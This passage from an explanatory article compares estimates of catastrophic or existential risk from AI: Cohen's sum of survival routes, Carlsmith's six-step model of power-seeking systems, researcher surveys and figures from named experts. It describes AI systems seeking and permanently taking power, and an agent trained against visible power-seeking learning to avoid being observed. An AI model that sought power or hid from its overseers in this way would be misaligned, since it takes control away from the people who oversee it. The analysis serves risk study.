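The result is a minimum only if the list is complete and none of the entries is too low. The 3 per cent is the entry most open to dispute, because it includes the possibility that progress stops between human-level AI and a machine that could take over the world. Anyone persuaded by Hanania's doubts about what intelligence can achieve, or by the physical obstacles RAND found, would put it much higher. Cohen accepts that they should raise it.

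### What happens when the inputs change

Adding the five figures assumes that no two of the routes would ever work in the same future. Cohen chose this treatment because it gives the highest possible chance of survival. If the routes were independent, some futures would contain two or three of them and others none. The chance that all five fail would then be

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.87 × 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.52,

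or 52 per cent. If they overlapped completely, so that the less likely routes worked only in futures where the laws worked too, survival would fall to 20 per cent and catastrophe would rise to 80 per cent. Some overlap seems likely, since a world that took the danger seriously enough to ban these machines would probably also produce more careful developers.

Changing one figure at a time gives these results:

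| Change to Cohen's figures | Catastrophe if the routes never overlap | Catastrophe if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 52% |
| An assumption fails in every careless developer's machine: 40% instead of 10% | 9% | 34% |
| Hardly anyone is careless, or no machine becomes that advanced: 30% instead of 3% | 12% | 37% |
| Laws work everywhere: 5% instead of 20% | 54% | 61% |

A reader who makes both of the hopeful changes and adds the routes to survival gets a total of 118 per cent, which is impossible. The routes must then overlap, and if they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent. Cohen's method of adding favours optimists only when all the figures are small.

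These results still assume AGI by 2070. Someone who gives that a 60 per cent chance would multiply 39 per cent by 0.6 and get 23 per cent, which excludes any catastrophe that follows if AGI arrives later.

### Carlsmith's six steps to disaster

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) listed the events that would have to happen for a catastrophe by 2070, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what power would do for them.

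| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far | Chance that the chain stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
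| They permanently take power from almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that skip one of the steps. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the steps. Raising only the two 40 per cent figures to 60 per cent would bring the product to nearly 12 per cent.

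Carlsmith acknowledges that his result is unsteady. When he tried low and high values for each step, the answer ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. He mentions that he worked on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, and that most of the people he discussed it with were involved because they were worried about it. Against that, he generally suspected that predictions this specific usually turn out wrong.

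### Why the two methods give such different answers

Part of the gap arises because Cohen and Carlsmith are estimating different things. Cohen assumes that AGI arrives, while Carlsmith gives a 35 per cent chance that nobody can affordably build the systems he has in mind by 2070. If we assume they can be built, Carlsmith's original figure rises from 5 per cent to about 8 per cent. His estimate also covers only the years to 2070, while Cohen's has no end date.

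Adding the chances of survival gives the same result as multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six steps. The last column of his table lists six ways to survive, one for each step at which the chain could stop. Since it can stop at only one, their probabilities can be added, and they total about 95 per cent. In an appendix, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in terms of how people would avoid disaster and again got about 95 per cent. He calls this only a modest check, because he had already grown used to his six steps and made the new figures agree with them.

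In practice the choice of list matters because people forget things. Suppose a traveller wants to estimate her chance of missing a flight. If she lists the ways she could catch it, such as by train or by taxi, she may not consider that the flight might leave late, and her estimate will be too high. If she lists a series of things that would make her miss it, such as the alarm failing and then no taxi coming, she may not consider that she might leave her passport at home, and her estimate will be too low. Cohen counts every future he hasn't listed as a catastrophe, while Carlsmith counts every future he hasn't listed as survival. Both admit some omissions in the other direction. Cohen says that a machine outside his argument might still kill people for other reasons, and Carlsmith says that his figure leaves out catastrophes in which one of his steps is false.

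People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who gives each of six steps 90 per cent gets 53 per cent for the whole chain. If a colleague splits each step in two and the same person gives all twelve 90 per cent, the result drops to 28 per cent without any new evidence. A list of ways to survive has the reverse problem. A cautious person won't give a large probability to any one of them, particularly one as elaborate as worldwide enforcement of a new law, so if the list is short, the total chance of survival stays low. A longer list could lower the estimate of disaster, because even far-fetched ways to survive tend to get a few per cent.

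Carlsmith points out a subtler difficulty with multiplying. To judge the fifth step, readers have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions. Precautions in that world are evidently poor, so a complete loss of control is more likely there than it seems today. Readers who don't fully adjust for this will give too low a probability. He still doesn't conclude that people should guess the final probability directly, because they may then overlook how many separate things have to go wrong.

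Carlsmith and Cohen's larger disagreement is about how hard it is to make machines safe, and they would still disagree if they used the same method. Carlsmith gives a 60 per cent chance that safe systems will not be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. He thinks it may be enough to train strongly against any power-seeking that developers can observe. Cohen expects an agent trained this way to learn to avoid being observed, and he thinks most safety research doesn't address the problem he describes. His adjustment for readers who disagree raises the chance of survival by only 2 percentage points, because he still expects some developers to think that almost any design is safe.

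### Surveys of researchers

Researchers get most published figures by asking people for a number, without using a list. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace has led all four, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace also argued that useful machines need not be single-minded.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Half gave 5 per cent or less, but a minority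 gave very high figures, which raised the mean.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median doubled to 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report. Across three versions of the question, 26 per cent of respondents gave at least a one-in-four chance. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and got answers from about 10 per cent. People who worry about extinction may have been more likely to reply, or busy people less likely, but it is impossible to tell from the answers. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

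Wording can change the answers by decades. In the same survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, they gave 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, notes a similar gap in the 2023 survey. It also suggests that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about what the technology can do. That could raise their estimates of both danger and benefit.

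Groups that assemble because of the danger give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers at a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, adding that this might not make the future bad. The organisers acknowledged that most people who attend such a summit have already decided that the risk deserves their attention. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. Their question was adapted from the AI Impacts one but added a phrase about AI development continuing unimpeded, so the wording may also have affected the answers.

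Forecasters who answer narrower questions tend to give lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For the period to 2100, the median was 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. Forecasters in an earlier tournament by the same institute put extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The IDM article is mainly about a panel of 272 experts who judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A loss of $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe under the panel's definition, so this result is much less alarming than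 it sounds.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers to the AI Impacts question from 241 models made by 33 developers. The answers are weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from text in which people discuss the published estimates.

### Estimates by named experts

The figure that received the most attention in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September, after Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was not an official Anthropic estimate and that Hubinger considered the risk from present models low. He was worried about a superintelligence emerging from AI systems that improve themselves. The summary at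 the top of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes his deadline to "this decade", which would be about six years earlier.

Hinton told the BBC that month that a 10 per cent chance within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. He also said nobody knows how to estimate it. He seems to have judged the figure reasonable without calculating one himself, so his answer and Hubinger's should not count as two independent calculations. He had earlier given 10 to 20 per cent and told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

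Other guesses cover almost the whole range. Axios gives 99.99 per cent for Yampolskiy, about 20 per cent for Musk and 10 to 25 per cent for Amodei, though Amodei's figure is for a catastrophic outcome, not necessarily extinction. LeCun gives no number but thinks a nuclear holocaust is much more likely. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Spread evenly, Hubinger's 10 per cent over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, and Williams's figure is about 33 per cent a year. Irving's figure can't be converted to a yearly rate because he gave no date.

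Some of the people quoted here know more than outsiders about what the companies are building, but the group is not a representative sample. Reporters sought them out because their figures were striking, and several have made AI risk their profession. Their estimates are also almost impossible to check. If everyone is still alive in ten years, that will fit an estimate of 10 per cent nearly as well as one of 0.01 per cent. Khlaaf makes much the same complaint as Vermeer in Scripps News, that claims nobody can disprove resemble religious ones.

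Hardly any of these numbers measures either doomsday story. Only Cohen's 39 per cent is based on the reward argument. The AI Impacts question covers every way that AI might ruin humanity's future, including terrorists using it to design a virus. Carlsmith's estimate covers machines that seek power because of any faulty goal, not just a fixation on reward. Hubinger's worry about superintelligence is closer to the story of the uncontainable superintelligence, but it doesn't rely on the containment theorem.
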